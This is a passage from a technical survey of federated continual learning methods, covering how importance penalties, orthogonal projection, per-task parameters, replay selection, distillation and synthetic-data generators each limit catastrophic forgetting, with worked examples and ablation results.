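A strong pull helps more when the clients differ more. The same trend appeared on CIFAR-100 and on a set of office photographs, but the effect is only two or three points, and on CIFAR-100 the spread between runs was more than one point. FedSSI also doesn't pool importance as the toy example does, because clients never exchange their estimates.

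The closest thing to a test of sharing importance estimates between clients comes from Yoon and colleagues, and its results are mixed. With five clients and tasks from eight image datasets, FedCurv reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for local EWC on top of a FedAvg variant. On tasks made from CIFAR-100, FedCurv reached 40.4% and the EWC combination reached 41.5%. Clients that used EWC alone, without averaging their models, did better than both, with 74.2% and 44.3%. The clients in these experiments were learning different tasks at the same time, and averaging their models apparently did more harm than sharing importance estimates could offset.

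### When the quadratic approximation fails

A quadratic penalty approximates the old loss well only near the weights where it was computed. Suppose the true loss is $w^2 + w^4$ and the penalty is $w^2$. At $w=0.1$ the penalty is about 1% too low, but at $w=2$ the loss is 20 and the penalty is only 4. The penalty is therefore least reliable for new tasks that need large changes to the model.

Ignoring interactions between pairs of weights causes a different error. If the old loss is $(w_1+w_2)^2$, the diagonal penalty is $w_1^2+w_2^2$. Moving from $(0,0)$ to $(1,-1)$ leaves the old loss unchanged, but the penalty is 2. Moving to $(1,1)$ raises the old loss by 4, but the penalty is still 2. The method can therefore block harmless changes and penalize harmful ones too little. The approximation also assumes that the old loss has zero slope at the anchor, which is often false when the anchor is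 an average of clients' models.

Even a perfect copy of the old loss would not teach the model to tell old classes from new ones, which partly explains why EWC barely beat doing nothing to prevent forgetting in the class-incremental comparison described earlier.

Xu and Li (2026), in *Historical Gradient Reconstruction for Adaptive Federated Continual Learning*, address the distance problem by measuring again. In their method, FedGRIT, clients do keep a few old examples. At the start of each round they use these to compute, for each old task $s$, a gradient and a compressed curvature matrix at the current shared model. The server averages them into $g_s$ and $H_s$ and sends the results back. During local training, each client then estimates how all participants' old data would pull on its present weights:

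$$\nabla f_s(w) \approx g_s + H_s\,(w - w_{\text{shared}}).$$

The approximation only has to hold for as far as a client moves in one round. The curvature matrix also isn't diagonal. It keeps the $r$ directions in which the curvature is strongest, and can therefore represent interactions between weights. At each step, the client chooses the weighted mixture of the old gradients and its new-task gradient that has the smallest length. If that mixture isn't zero, a small step against it lowers every one of the estimated losses. (The true losses may still rise, and so may the losses of the averaged model.)

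With nine old tasks and ten directions per task, each refresh would require a FedGRIT client to download roughly 100 times as many numbers as the model has weights. The server also sees each client's gradients on its old tasks separately, and Xu and Li point out that neither the compression nor the averaging protects against someone inferring the data from them. FedGRIT had the highest mean final accuracy among the methods they tested on four class- and domain-incremental benchmarks.

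### Keeping updates out of the directions old tasks use

Federated orthogonal training, or FOT, from Bakman and co-authors, places no penalty on any particular weight. It relies on the fact that a layer of a neural network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. If training changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, the layer's output changes by $\Delta W\,x$. Let the columns of $X$ be the inputs that the layer received from old data. If

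$$\Delta W\,X = 0,$$

the layer treats the old data exactly as before. If this holds in the first layer, the second layer also receives the same inputs as before, and so on, so that the whole network gives unchanged answers on old data.

Taken literally, this would stop learning. With enough old examples, the inputs point in every possible direction, and only $\Delta W=0$ satisfies the equation. But most of the inputs' size usually lies in far fewer directions. FOT collects these as the columns of a matrix $O$, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. After averaging the clients' updates, the server removes the part that would affect those directions:

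$$\Delta W \leftarrow \Delta W - \Delta W\,O\,O^\top.$$

For example, suppose a unit has two inputs that are always equal on old data. A proposed weight change of $(3,1)$ would raise its output on the old input $(1,1)$ by 4. Projecting out the $(1,1)$ direction turns the change into $(1,-1)$, which does not affect that output. If the two values in an old input were only nearly equal, as in $(1, 0.9)$, the output would change by 0.1 instead of 3.9. Projection also limits learning on the new task, because the output on a new input $(1,0)$ changes by 1 instead of 3.

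Computing $O$ requires the old inputs, which the server must not see. FOT spends one extra round on this at the end of each task:

1. The server sends out the finished model and the current $O$.
2. Each client runs its data through the model, records the inputs $X_k$ to each layer, and removes the part that $O$ already covers.
3. The client multiplies the rest by a matrix $G_k$ of random numbers and sends the product $A_k = X_k G_k$. Its size doesn't depend on how many examples the client has.
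4. The server adds up the products. Each column of the sum is a random mixture of all clients' inputs, in which the strongest directions dominate, so a standard decomposition (the SVD) recovers them approximately.
5. The server adds to $O$ the fewest directions that bring the covered share of the inputs above a threshold, for example 90%.

Since the server needs only the sum, the clients can use secure aggregation, a protocol that hides the individual terms. The sum doesn't depend on which client holds which example. Clients store nothing between tasks, and for the small ResNet in the experiments they sent 0.64 MB in the extra round, compared with 2.56 MB for the model. The first layer's product is the most sensitive because the inputs to that layer are the images themselves. Freezing the first layer after task 1 avoids sending this product again, and on Mini-ImageNet this did not reduce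 accuracy.

The best evidence for projecting updates at the server comes from a test of projecting them on the clients. Bakman and co-authors ran a version in which each client found the directions of its own old data and projected its own updates away from them. On CIFAR-100, with at most two classes per client and task, this version reached 34.2% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for plain FedAvg and 66.3% for FOT, which projects at the server. Local projection can plausibly do worse than no projection because it protects each client's old data only from that client's own updates. If client A's old inputs lie along one axis and client B's along another, A can change only the weights that B's old data use, and B can change only those that A's old data use.

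The threshold determines how much room is left for new tasks. Bakman and co-authors varied it on the same skewed CIFAR-100 stream of ten tasks:

| Threshold | First task, at the end | Last task, at the end | Average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 51.9% | 76.2% | 67.7% | 2.2 points |
| 0.87 | 53.8% | 71.5% | 66.3% | 1.1 points |
| 0.93 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 63.3% | 0.1 points |
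| 0.96 | 62.4% | 64.5% | 61.4% | −0.1 points |

The loosest setting had the highest average, so an even lower threshold might have been better. Nearly eliminating forgetting lowered the score on the last task by about 12 points.

$O$ only grows. By the end of training it covered between 33% and 90% of the available directions, depending on the dataset and split. If it covers all of them, the projection deletes every update and the model stops learning. The remaining choices are to accept more forgetting or to use wider layers, which have more directions.

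Results differ on how soon this matters. In Bakman and co-authors' CIFAR-100 tests, FOT did better than separate models trained for each task (66.3% against 61.9% with skewed data), so earlier tasks seem to have helped later ones more than the projection hurt them. In the FedQCL experiments discussed below, FOT again forgot almost nothing but ended about ten points behind the best replay baseline on CIFAR-100. Bakman's group trained for 1,000 rounds per task and the FedQCL group for 10, with different networks, so projected updates may need longer to learn the same thing.

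FOT needs a signal that a task has ended so it can run the extra round. It also has a separate output layer for each task, and someone has to specify which one to use. In Li and co-authors' domain-incremental tests, where the classes stay the same, FOT beat FedAvg by less than half a point on two of three datasets and by about five points on the third.

### Giving each task its own parameters

FedWeIT, the method of Yoon and co-authors, prevents overwriting by storing part of the model separately for each task. The weights that client $c$ uses for task $t$ are

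$$\theta_c^{(t)} = B_c \odot m_c^{(t)} + A_c^{(t)} + \sum_{i\neq c}\,\sum_{j<t} \alpha_{i,j}^{(t)}\,A_i^{(j)}.$$

$B_c$ is the client's copy of the base weights, which it refreshes from the server's average in every round. The mask $m_c^{(t)}$ has one number per output unit of a layer, many of them zero, and selects the parts of the base that are useful for this task ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication). $A_c^{(t)}$ contains corrections specific to the task and is almost entirely zeros. The last term lets clients borrow from one another. $A_i^{(j)}$ contains the corrections that client $i$ learned for its task $j$, and client $c$ learns the coefficients $\alpha$ that set how much of each to use.

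The base still changes as new tasks arrive, which would damage old tasks that use it. The training loss therefore has two additional terms:

$$\mathcal{L}\bigl(\theta_c^{(t)}\bigr) + \lambda_1\,\bigl(\lVert m\rVert_1 + \lVert A\rVert_1\bigr) + \lambda_2 \sum_{i<t} \bigl\lVert \Delta B_c \odot m_c^{(i)} + \Delta A_c^{(i)} \bigr\rVert^2.$$

The $\lambda_1$ term pushes most entries of the masks and corrections to zero. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises any net change in the weights of an old task. If a base weight rises from 2.0 to 2.3 and an old task uses it in full, the client can cancel the effect without any old data by lowering that task's correction by 0.3.

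In each round, a client sends only the masked base weights, about 30% of the network. At the end of a task it also sends the corrections, about 3%. Sending only these weights cut uploads per task from 1.22 to 0.37 GB across five clients. The server averages the base weights and keeps the corrections in a library. With 100 clients and ten tasks each, the library would be about as large as 30 full models, so the server sends each client a random sample of the corrections.

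Yoon and co-authors removed the parts one at a time, on 50 tasks made from eight image datasets:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84.1% |
| Clients don't share task-specific corrections | 79.2% |
| No masks | 78.7% |
| Clients don't share base weights | 77.9% |
| No task-specific corrections at all | 65.7% |

Removing the $\lambda_2$ term reduced accuracy from 84.4% to 56.8%, and accuracy on old tasks fell by about 32 points on average. So most of the protection comes from the per-task corrections and from adjusting them when the base changes. Removing the $\lambda_1$ term raised accuracy to 87.1% but used five times as much memory.

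Borrowing is the more original idea, but it has a smaller effect. Clients that used a similar split into shared and task-specific weights but never communicated reached 81.4%, so federation added less than three points here (and about four on CIFAR-100). The coefficients were sensible, though. A client learning handwritten digits gave most weight to corrections from clients that had learned traffic signs and house numbers, without being told what data the corrections came from.

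FedWeIT's main weakness is that a client must know which task $t$ an image belongs to before classifying it, because the task determines the mask, the corrections, the coefficients and the output layer. Without knowing the task, the client would have to run the image through one network per task and compare the outputs. In the 50-task experiment, each network would assign one of its own five classes to any image, and there is no reason to expect their confidence scores to be comparable. This is the class-incremental problem described earlier. The method suits a hospital that runs a separate test for each disease better than one that needs a single model to name the disease.

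### Treating forgetting as a queue to control

EWC's $\lambda$ and FOT's threshold are fixed in advance or follow a fixed schedule, regardless of how much the model forgets during training. *Federated Continual Learning as a Distributed Drift-Plus-Penalty Control Problem* proposes FedQCL, which adjusts the protection according to measured forgetting. The idea comes from the control of communication networks, where an operator tries to keep queues of waiting data short while minimising some other quantity. In FedQCL, the queue contains forgetting that exceeds an allowance.

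Each client keeps a few hundred old examples and one number $Q_k$ for each old task $k$. Let $\ell_k(w)$ be the loss on the stored examples from task $k$, let $w_{\text{prev}}$ be the shared model at the end of the previous task, and let $\delta$ be the allowed increase. After each round of local training, the client updates

$$Q_k \leftarrow \max\bigl\{\,Q_k + \ell_k(w) - \ell_k(w_{\text{prev}}) - \delta,\; 0\,\bigr\}.$$

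It then trains on

$$V\,F(w) + \sum_{k} Q_k\,\ell_k(w),$$

where $F$ is the loss on the new task and $V$ sets the emphasis on learning it. Suppose the old loss was 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1. If the loss rises to 0.9, the queue grows to 0.3. If it is 0.8 after the next round, the queue grows to 0.5, and the old task has more influence on training. Once the loss falls to 0.4, the queue shrinks to 0.3.

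Under the update rule, $Q_k$ starts at zero and rises by at least the excess in every round, so the average increase in the old loss over $n$ rounds is at most $\delta + Q_k/n$. A short queue therefore means that forgetting stayed near the allowance. This guarantee covers only the client's own model on its own stored examples, not the averaged model or other clients' old data, so the gap between local and pooled protection remains. The reference $w_{\text{prev}}$ also moves with every task, so the loss on the first task can rise by $\delta$ with each new task without lengthening the queue. The experiments used $\delta=1$, a generous allowance.

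The ablations vary both $V$ and $\delta$. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the latest task was low at $V=10$ and peaked at a $V$ of about 100 to 200. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of 200 classes, it kept rising up to $V=1000$. This fits the intended trade-off, but $V$ also multiplies the size of every training step on new data. With the learning rate of 0.005, $V=200$ gives an effective rate of 1, so accuracy at small values of $V$ may be low partly because training is too slow. For $\delta$, values between about −1 and 1 gave the best balance. A large $\delta$ keeps the queue at zero, and by the formula the stored examples then have no influence on training.

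Like FedGRIT, FedQCL depends on stored examples, so in effect it decides how much weight to give replay. In its main experiments, the model is given the task at test time and the data are split only slightly unevenly across clients. Without the task, FedQCL reached 24.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with nearly identical clients and 14.7% with strongly skewed ones. These results used an extra term that keeps the model's outputs on stored examples close to its earlier outputs. They were less than a percentage point ahead of DER++, a replay method that also matches earlier outputs but has no queue.

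## Replaying old examples, stored or generated

FedGRIT and FedQCL both work only if clients keep some old examples. Other questions are which examples a client should keep, what it can do if it may not keep any, and which devices take on the extra storage and computation. The options range from storing old images on each client to having the server train a generator without receiving any images.

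### Choosing which images to store

In the simplest form of replay, each client keeps a random sample of its data from every task. This requires storage and some extra training on the client, but no additional work on the server. With fixed storage, the client can keep fewer examples of each class as new classes arrive. A client with room for 100 images can keep ten per class after a first task with ten classes, five per class after a second, and only one per class once there are 100 classes. Babakniya, Fabian and colleagues (2023) add in *A Data-Free Approach to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting in Federated Class Incremental Learning* that a client leaving the federation takes its stored examples with it, while a client that joins later has nothing from earlier tasks.

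Non-IID data can also leave the federation's combined memory unbalanced. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 images from the first task, hospital B has 100, and each may keep 50. Each hospital has 40 images of a disease that the other has never seen. If both choose at random, A will keep about two images of its disease and B will keep about 20 of its own. The federation started with equal numbers of both, but its memory now holds about ten times as many images of B's disease. There is also about a one in eight chance that A keeps no image of its disease. Neither hospital can notice the imbalance, because each sampled its own data fairly.

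Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Replay in Federated Incremental Learning*, proposed Re-Fed, in which clients still choose alone but use the shared model to judge their images. When a new task arrives, each client does the following:

1. It trains a temporary copy of the shared model on the old images it still has. As in FedSSI, a penalty of strength $q$ keeps the copy near the shared model.
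2. At each training step, it records the squared size of the gradient that each image produces.
3. It adds these up for each image, dividing the value from step 2 by two, the value from step 3 by three, and so on.
4. It keeps the images with the highest totals and trains on them together with the new task.

An image with a large gradient changes the model a lot, so losing it would alter training more than losing an image the model already handles well. If one image has values of 4 and then 1, and another has 2 and then 3, both add up to 5, but their Re-Fed scores are 4.5 and 3.5 because the second value counts half as much. The best $q$ depends on the skew, as it did in FedSSI. On Tiny-ImageNet, when clients differed greatly, a strong pull ($q=2$) gave 22.3% accuracy and a weak one ($q=0.125$) gave 18.0%. When clients were nearly alike, the weak pull gave 32.1% and the strong one 29.0%.

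In the 2024 ablation, Li and co-authors also reversed the ranking, so that clients kept the images Re-Fed scores as least useful. This lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 4.0 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which suggests that the choice of images has a moderate effect. The choice matters only when memory is scarce. On CIFAR-100, when each client could hold 1,000 images, including those of the new task, Re-Fed scored 25.6% and FedAvg with naively chosen images scored 17.2%. With room for 3,000, both scored 29.9%, as expected, because the 20 clients had only 2,500 images each on average and could keep nearly all of them.

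Re-Fed's clients know about one another only through the shared model, and none of them knows what the others have stored. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Class-wise Balancing Data Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, looked into the memories that Re-Fed built on CIFAR-100 and found uneven numbers of images per class. By the fourth task, one class had disappeared entirely. Their own method, FedCBDR, lets the server coordinate the choice:

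1. At the end of a task, each client runs its images through the shared model and puts the resulting features in a table with one row per image.
2. It scrambles the table with two random orthogonal matrices, which rotate the data without stretching it. One matrix belongs to the client alone and mixes the rows. All clients share the other, which mixes the columns.
3. The server stacks the scrambled tables, decomposes the result with the SVD, and returns to each client the part that belongs to its rows. The client can undo its own scrambling of the rows.
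4. The client computes a *leverage score* for each image and sends the scores to the server.
5. The server draws images at random from the whole federation, favouring high scores, and tells each client which of its images to keep.

A leverage score measures how much an image contributes to directions in feature space that few other images cover. Suppose four images have the features $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The three identical ones share the credit for their direction and score ⅓ each, while the last one scores 1. If the server draws in proportion to the scores, the lone image has the same chance as the other three together. Rare classes therefore get more space without the server seeing any labels, provided that different classes have clearly different features. (In the calculation, only the columns of the SVD that correspond to real feature directions may count. Over all columns,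 every image would score 1.)

FedCBDR also changes the training loss, because new images still far outnumber the stored ones. It gives stored images more weight and new images less, and it rescales the model's scores for old and new classes by different factors before turning them into probabilities. In the 2025 ablation, nearly all of the gain came from the coordinated memory. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks with moderate skew, a model without replay reached 9.4%, adding the coordinated memory raised this to 46.3%, and adding the loss correction raised it to 46.5%.

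That comparison doesn't separate the benefit of balanced memory from the benefit of having any memory. A better test is the comparison with Re-Fed, which reached 39.5% with the same budget. The gap between the two memories was much larger under the strongest skew (44.0% against 29.3%) than under mild skew (46.5% against 41.0%). This is good evidence that local selection fails because of non-IID data, although the federation had only five clients. The method requires each client to upload features for all its images, scrambled or not. It also can't help much with a class that is rare in the whole federation, which Qi and co-authors leave as an open problem.

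### Distilling from the old model

A client can also keep the old model and use its answers as a guide. This is *distillation*. For each image, the old model produces a score $z_i$ for every class $i$, and the client turns the scores into softened probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The number $\tau$ is the temperature. With $\tau=1$ these are the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher $\tau$ makes them more even. Suppose the old model gives a picture of a cat the scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and −1 for lorry:

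| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, $\tau=1$ | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Old model, $\tau=2$ | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Model in training, $\tau=2$ | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The softened row shows more clearly that this cat looks somewhat like a dog and hardly at all like a lorry. The label "cat" contains none of this. The last row belongs to a model that has begun to forget, with scores of 3, 3 and 1. The client adds a penalty for the difference between the two softened rows, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

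$$\text{loss on the true labels} \;+\; \lambda \sum_i p_i^{\text{old}} \log \frac{p_i^{\text{old}}}{p_i^{\text{new}}}.$$

Here the sum is $0.36 - 0.13 - 0.05 = 0.18$. It would be zero if the model still gave the old answers.

The penalty needs no labels, so it works on any image, including images of the new classes. If the client uses those, it stores only one extra model. It is less clear how well this protects old classes. In *Exemplar-condensed Federated Class-incremental Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that distillation without old images did slightly better on CIFAR-100 than replaying 100 stored images per client (21.4% against 18.7% after ten tasks). But Babakniya and co-authors tested a method with two teachers, the client's own earlier model and the current shared model, and found no gain over FedAvg with 50 clients. In *Data-Free Federated Class Incremental Learning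 with Diffusion-Based Generative Memory*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured a gain of 12 points for the same method with ten clients and fewer tasks. A plausible reason for the lack of gain with 50 clients is that a client's own earlier model is poor at recognizing classes that only other clients had, and the current shared model may already have forgotten them.

Distillation should work better on images that resemble the old ones. CFeD, which Ma, Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a *proxy dataset* of unlabelled images from outside the task stream. Clients use proxy images to keep the new model's answers close to the old model's, and the server uses them to repair some of the damage from averaging. This method doesn't require anyone to retain private data, but it does require suitable images. The old model's answers on holiday photos will contain little of what it learned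 about X-rays, and a hospital that can't store old scans may not have a public collection of similar ones either.

*Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLFC, which combines stored images with distillation and addresses two weaknesses of that combination. One is class imbalance. If a batch contains 60 images of new classes and four of old ones, most of the images train the model to lower its scores for the old classes.

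GLFC corrects this by changing how much each image counts in training. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4, the gradient at that class's output has size $1-0.4=0.6$. GLFC divides this by the average size for the image's group (old or new classes) to get the image's weight. If the average is 0.4 among old images and 0.8 among new ones, an old image with 0.6 gets a weight of 1.5, and a new image with 0.6 gets 0.75. The correction evens out the pace at which the model learns new classes and forgets old ones. GLFC also uses a variant of the distillation loss that preserves similarities between classes, like the one between cats and dogs in the table.

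The other weakness is the choice of teacher. The shared model changes in every round, and with non-IID clients the version from the last round of a task isn't necessarily the best one on that task's classes. No client can check which version is best, because none has images of all the classes. GLFC adds a separate *proxy server* to choose the teacher. Clients send it gradients computed on slightly altered example images, and it uses these to reconstruct approximate images of the classes. It tests successive versions of the shared model on the reconstructions and sends clients the best one to distil from. Clients must store images and a second model, and communicate slightly more. The method also requires a server that deliberately reconstructs images from gradients, which a later section on privacy discusses.

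*No One Left Behind* (2023) introduces GLFC's successor, LGA. Because the model forgets some old classes faster than others, LGA adapts both the image weights and the distillation loss to how fast the model forgets each class. It also gives the proxy server more varied versions of the reconstructed images, so that the server can choose the old model more accurately. These corrections have no effect when the data stream brings no new classes. When Li and co-authors ran GLFC on domain-incremental data, it reduced to FedAvg and gave identical scores.

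### From condensed images to generators on the clients

Stored images take up the same space whether they are informative or not. In ECoral, by Sun and co-authors, each client *condenses* its data into a few synthetic images. The client adjusts the pixels of these images until training on them changes the model in nearly the same way as training on the real ones. To do this, it minimises the distance between the gradient from the condensed images of a class and the gradient from a batch of real images of that class. Additional losses preserve the relations between classes, and a small shared generative model provides features of classes that the client has never seen.

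The resulting images are mostly hard for a person to recognise. In the ablation on CIFAR-100, plain replay reached 18.7% accuracy after ten tasks, versions with parts of the condensation reached up to 24.1%, and the full method, which also distils from the previous model, reached 28.0%. Sun and co-authors note that the advantage shrinks on more complex datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, a standard method that combines stored images with distillation had higher final accuracy than the full method, 22.8% against 20.9%.

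A generator takes up a fixed amount of space but can produce any number of images, whereas a client that stores condensed images can keep only as many as fit. In FedCIL, which Daiqing Qi, Handong Zhao and Sheng Li proposed in 2023, each client trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on its own data. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random noise into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these from real images while the generator learns to make them harder to distinguish. FedCIL uses a variant whose discriminator also classifies the images. When the next task arrives, the client replays images from the generator.

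After averaging, the server creates images with the generators the clients sent and trains the merged model further on them. This *consolidation* step helps because each client's generator covers only that client's data, while the server can mix images from all of them. Clients do most of the extra work. Babakniya and co-authors found that a client took about 15 times as long per round as with FedAvg, even in the first task.

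Clients also often have too little data to train a GAN. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so splitting it over ten tasks and 100 clients leaves each client 50 images per task, or about five per class. Babakniya and co-authors found FedCIL hard to tune beyond the small images it was designed for. On their two larger datasets it performed badly or didn't converge, though they add that more client resources might have helped.

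### Training a generator on the server without data

The server has plenty of computing power and a copy of the shared model, but no images. It can train a generator to produce images that the shared model classifies as, for example, "bicycle". Methods like this are called *data-free* because they need only the trained classifier, not the data it was trained on. TARGET, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), applied the idea to federated class-incremental learning. After each task, the server trains a generator against the shared model and produces synthetic images. Clients then train on their new data and use the synthetic images to distil from the old shared model.

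MFCL, from Babakniya and co-authors, sends clients the generator itself. At the end of each task, the server freezes the shared model and trains the generator as follows:

1. It draws a vector of random numbers. The largest of the first $q$ entries determines the intended class, where $q$ is the number of classes so far. If there are three classes and the vector begins 0.2, 1.1, −0.4, the image should belong to class 2.
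2. The generator turns the vector into an image, and the shared model classifies it. A *classification loss* penalises the generator if the answer isn't the intended class.
3. A *diversity loss* looks at the average of the model's answers over a whole batch. It is lowest when this average is equal for all classes, so the generator can't produce only a few easy classes.
4. A *batch-statistics loss* compares the synthetic images with what the model remembers about real ones. Many networks contain normalisation layers that store the mean and spread of the signals that passed through them in training. The loss penalises synthetic images that produce different values. If a layer's stored mean is 0 and its stored spread is 1, and the synthetic images have a mean of 1 with the same spread, that layer adds ½.
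5. An *image-prior loss* compares each image with a blurred copy of itself, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs usually have similar values.

Once per task, the server trains the generator to minimize a fixed weighted sum of the four losses. This training doesn't need updates from individual clients, so it is compatible with secure aggregation.

During the next task, each client holds the generator, the old shared model and the current one, and trains with three losses. The simplest is the ordinary loss on its new images, computed over only the new classes. Without this restriction, every new image would also lower the scores of all old classes, as in the earlier MNIST experiment.

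The model still has to learn to tell old classes from new ones. For this part of the training, MFCL uses a mixture of real new images and synthetic old ones, and freezes everything except the last layer. If the whole model were trained on this mixture, it could separate the classes by learning to detect synthetic images. Freezing the earlier layers stops the features from adapting in this way, although the last layer can still exploit any difference the existing features capture.

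The third loss is a form of distillation that works on features instead of probabilities:

$$\lVert W f_{\text{new}}(x) - W f_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, and $W$ is the frozen last layer of the old model. Because of the multiplication by $W$, a change in the features counts only as far as it would alter the old model's scores, so the model can freely change any feature that the old classes don't use.

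Babakniya and co-authors removed the losses one at a time in 2023, on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks and 50 clients:

| Version | Accuracy after the last task | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 33.3% | 28.3 points |
| No image-prior loss | 32.4% | 29.5 points |
| No batch-statistics loss | 24.4% | 46.0 points |
| No diversity loss | 22.3% | 44.8 points |
| No training of the last layer on mixed images | 24.6% | 42.9 points |
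| No feature distillation | 16.3% | 53.6 points |
| New images also affect old classes | 11.3% | 72.2 points |
| Clients treat synthetic images like real ones | 11.6% | 60.5 points |

In the last row, clients have the same kind of generator but use its images in ordinary training. This version averaged 25.7% over all ten stages, barely more than FedAvg without replay (22.3%) and far below the full method (45.0%). So how clients use synthetic images matters at least as much as how the server makes them.

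MFCL needs little storage on clients because the generator stays the same size as the number of tasks grows, and a client can delete it and download it again later. It also gives a new client access to classes it never had. However, clients must do extra computation and downloading, and the server must train the generator.

### Anchoring features to text

In TARGET and MFCL, the generator learns from a classifier that was trained only to classify correctly, so the features of one class don't necessarily cluster together. The generator has to search a disordered feature space, in which the classifier may confidently label an image of a cat as a dog. *Text-Enhanced Data-free Approach for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2024) changes the classifier's training to make it easier to invert. Its method, LANDER, gives each class a fixed anchor point in feature space.

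The anchors come from a pretrained language model. The server feeds it a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and receives a vector that represents its meaning. It does this once per class and sends the vectors to all clients. During training, each client adds a *bounding loss* for its new images:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; \lVert e_y - P f(x)\rVert^2 - r\bigr).$$

$e_y$ is the anchor for the image's class and $P$ is a small layer that converts the features to the anchor's dimension. With the radius $r=0.015$ that LANDER uses, an image at a squared distance of 0.010 adds nothing to the loss, while one at 0.040 adds 0.025. LANDER allows this tolerance because clients' data are non-IID. A client with only a few dog images could easily push all their features onto the anchor, which would erase the differences between them. Tran and co-authors found that setting $r$ to zero clearly reduced accuracy when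 clients' data differed.

The server's generator also uses the anchors, starting from the one for the intended class instead of from noise. Randomness comes from one layer that the server repeatedly resets. The server applies the bounding loss to the synthetic images too, which keeps them near the region where real images of the class lie. To make the images more diverse, it trains a second classifier to imitate the shared model and rewards the generator for images on which the two disagree. Clients distil on both the probabilities and the features of the resulting images.

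LANDER also puts more weight on preserving old knowledge as classes accumulate. With ten new classes per task, its formula makes the weight on distillation, relative to new learning, nine times as high in the tenth task as in the second. This is sensible, since the model then has to retain 90 old classes rather than ten, but it makes the new ones harder to learn.

An informative ablation from 2024 replaced the class names with numbers, so that the phrase became something like "a photo of a 37". On CIFAR-100 in five tasks, with the same mix of data on each client, accuracy fell only from 52.6% to 50.1%, which was still far above TARGET's 36.3%. An older and much simpler text model did as well as the default one, to within 0.2 points. The meaning of the class names therefore contributes little, and most of the benefit probably comes from having any fixed anchors that all clients and the server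 share. (LANDER differs from TARGET in other ways too, so the anchors may not explain the whole gap.)

### Diffusion models as a memory

GANs are unstable to train. Diffusion models, used in many current image programs, learn to remove noise from images in small steps and can then turn pure noise into a picture. DFedDGM, the method of Wang and co-authors, instead gives each client a diffusion model. After a task, the client trains this model on its own images and never shares the model. During the next task, the client generates synthetic images, labels them with the old shared model, and trains on them together with its new data, using distillation on both probabilities and features.

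Two additions deal with the quality of the images. A *balanced sampler* puts equally many images of every class into each training batch, repeating images from rare classes as needed, so that the diffusion model also learns classes for which the client has few examples. An *entropy filter* discards synthetic images whose label is doubtful, based on how evenly the classifier spreads its probability across the classes. With four classes, the entropy is 1.39 if each gets a probability of 0.25, but only 0.17 if one gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each.

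Wang and co-authors describe high entropy as a sign of confidence and keep the images with the highest values, but under their formula these are the images the model is least sure about. In their 2024 ablation on CIFAR-100, removing the filter reduced accuracy, so either the code does the opposite of the description or ambiguous images are useful. The balanced sampler and the distillation loss were also important. Generating 2,000 images worked better than 500 or 3,000, since too few images protect the old classes poorly and too many interfere with learning the new ones.

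Each client in DFedDGM starts its diffusion model from the previous one and continues training it on only the new task's images. The same procedure causes catastrophic forgetting in classifiers, though Wang and co-authors expect it to preserve the old classes here. The ablation doesn't address this risk. Unlike a client in MFCL, a client can generate only what it has seen. DFedDGM needs no more communication than FedAvg, but it requires more computation from clients, because diffusion models are slow both to train and to sample from.

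### Why synthetic images get worse as classes grow more numerous and varied

A classifier stores only what it needs to separate the classes, not everything about how they look. With ten classes, a patch of blue and two wings may be enough to identify an aeroplane. When the server trains a generator against this classifier, the training doesn't reward any detail beyond that. If later tasks add gulls and kites, the model needs the missing details to tell them from aeroplanes, and no synthetic image contains them. Matching the stored statistics helps, but these describe all classes together and can't recover the variety within one class.

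Errors also accumulate, because each generator learns from a shared model that was itself trained with earlier synthetic images. In MFCL, the shared model classified only 35.5% of test images correctly after nine tasks. The generator for the tenth task learned from this model, so it reproduced the model's errors about the old classes. The generator's classification loss can't reveal these errors, because it only measures whether the shared model assigns each synthetic image its intended label.

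Qi and co-authors split the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into either five or ten tasks, which allows a rough check of whether errors accumulate from task to task. Under moderate skew, LANDER fell from 47.6% to 33.5% when the number of tasks doubled. Re-Fed, which replays real images, went from 38.4% to 39.5%, even though it stored only half as many per task. This difference fits the idea that errors accumulate, because real images don't deteriorate when the model does.

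The main problem for generators on the clients is having too little data per class. With more classes, there are fewer real images of each to learn from and fewer synthetic images of each to replay. A client with 2,000 synthetic images has 25 for each of 80 old classes, but only 12 or 13 for each of 160. In Li and co-authors' experiments on digits and office photographs, FedCIL beat FedAvg with stored images. It lost to the same method on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and on DomainNet, which has 345 categories in six styles, from photographs to quick sketches. On DomainNet, FedCIL scored 47.3% and FedAvg with stored images scored 51.7%.

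The number of classes isn't decisive by itself. LANDER reached 43.2% after five tasks on ImageNet but only 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, which is a much smaller dataset drawn from ImageNet. This is probably because ImageNet has more and sharper training images, which produce a better classifier and so a better teacher for the generator.

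## Pretrained models: small trainable parts and closed-form solutions

In the methods described so far, clients mostly train a whole network, often from scratch and on little data. Many recent methods instead start from a network already trained on millions of images. A common choice is ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another through layers of "attention". Clients freeze nearly all of this backbone and train only a small part.

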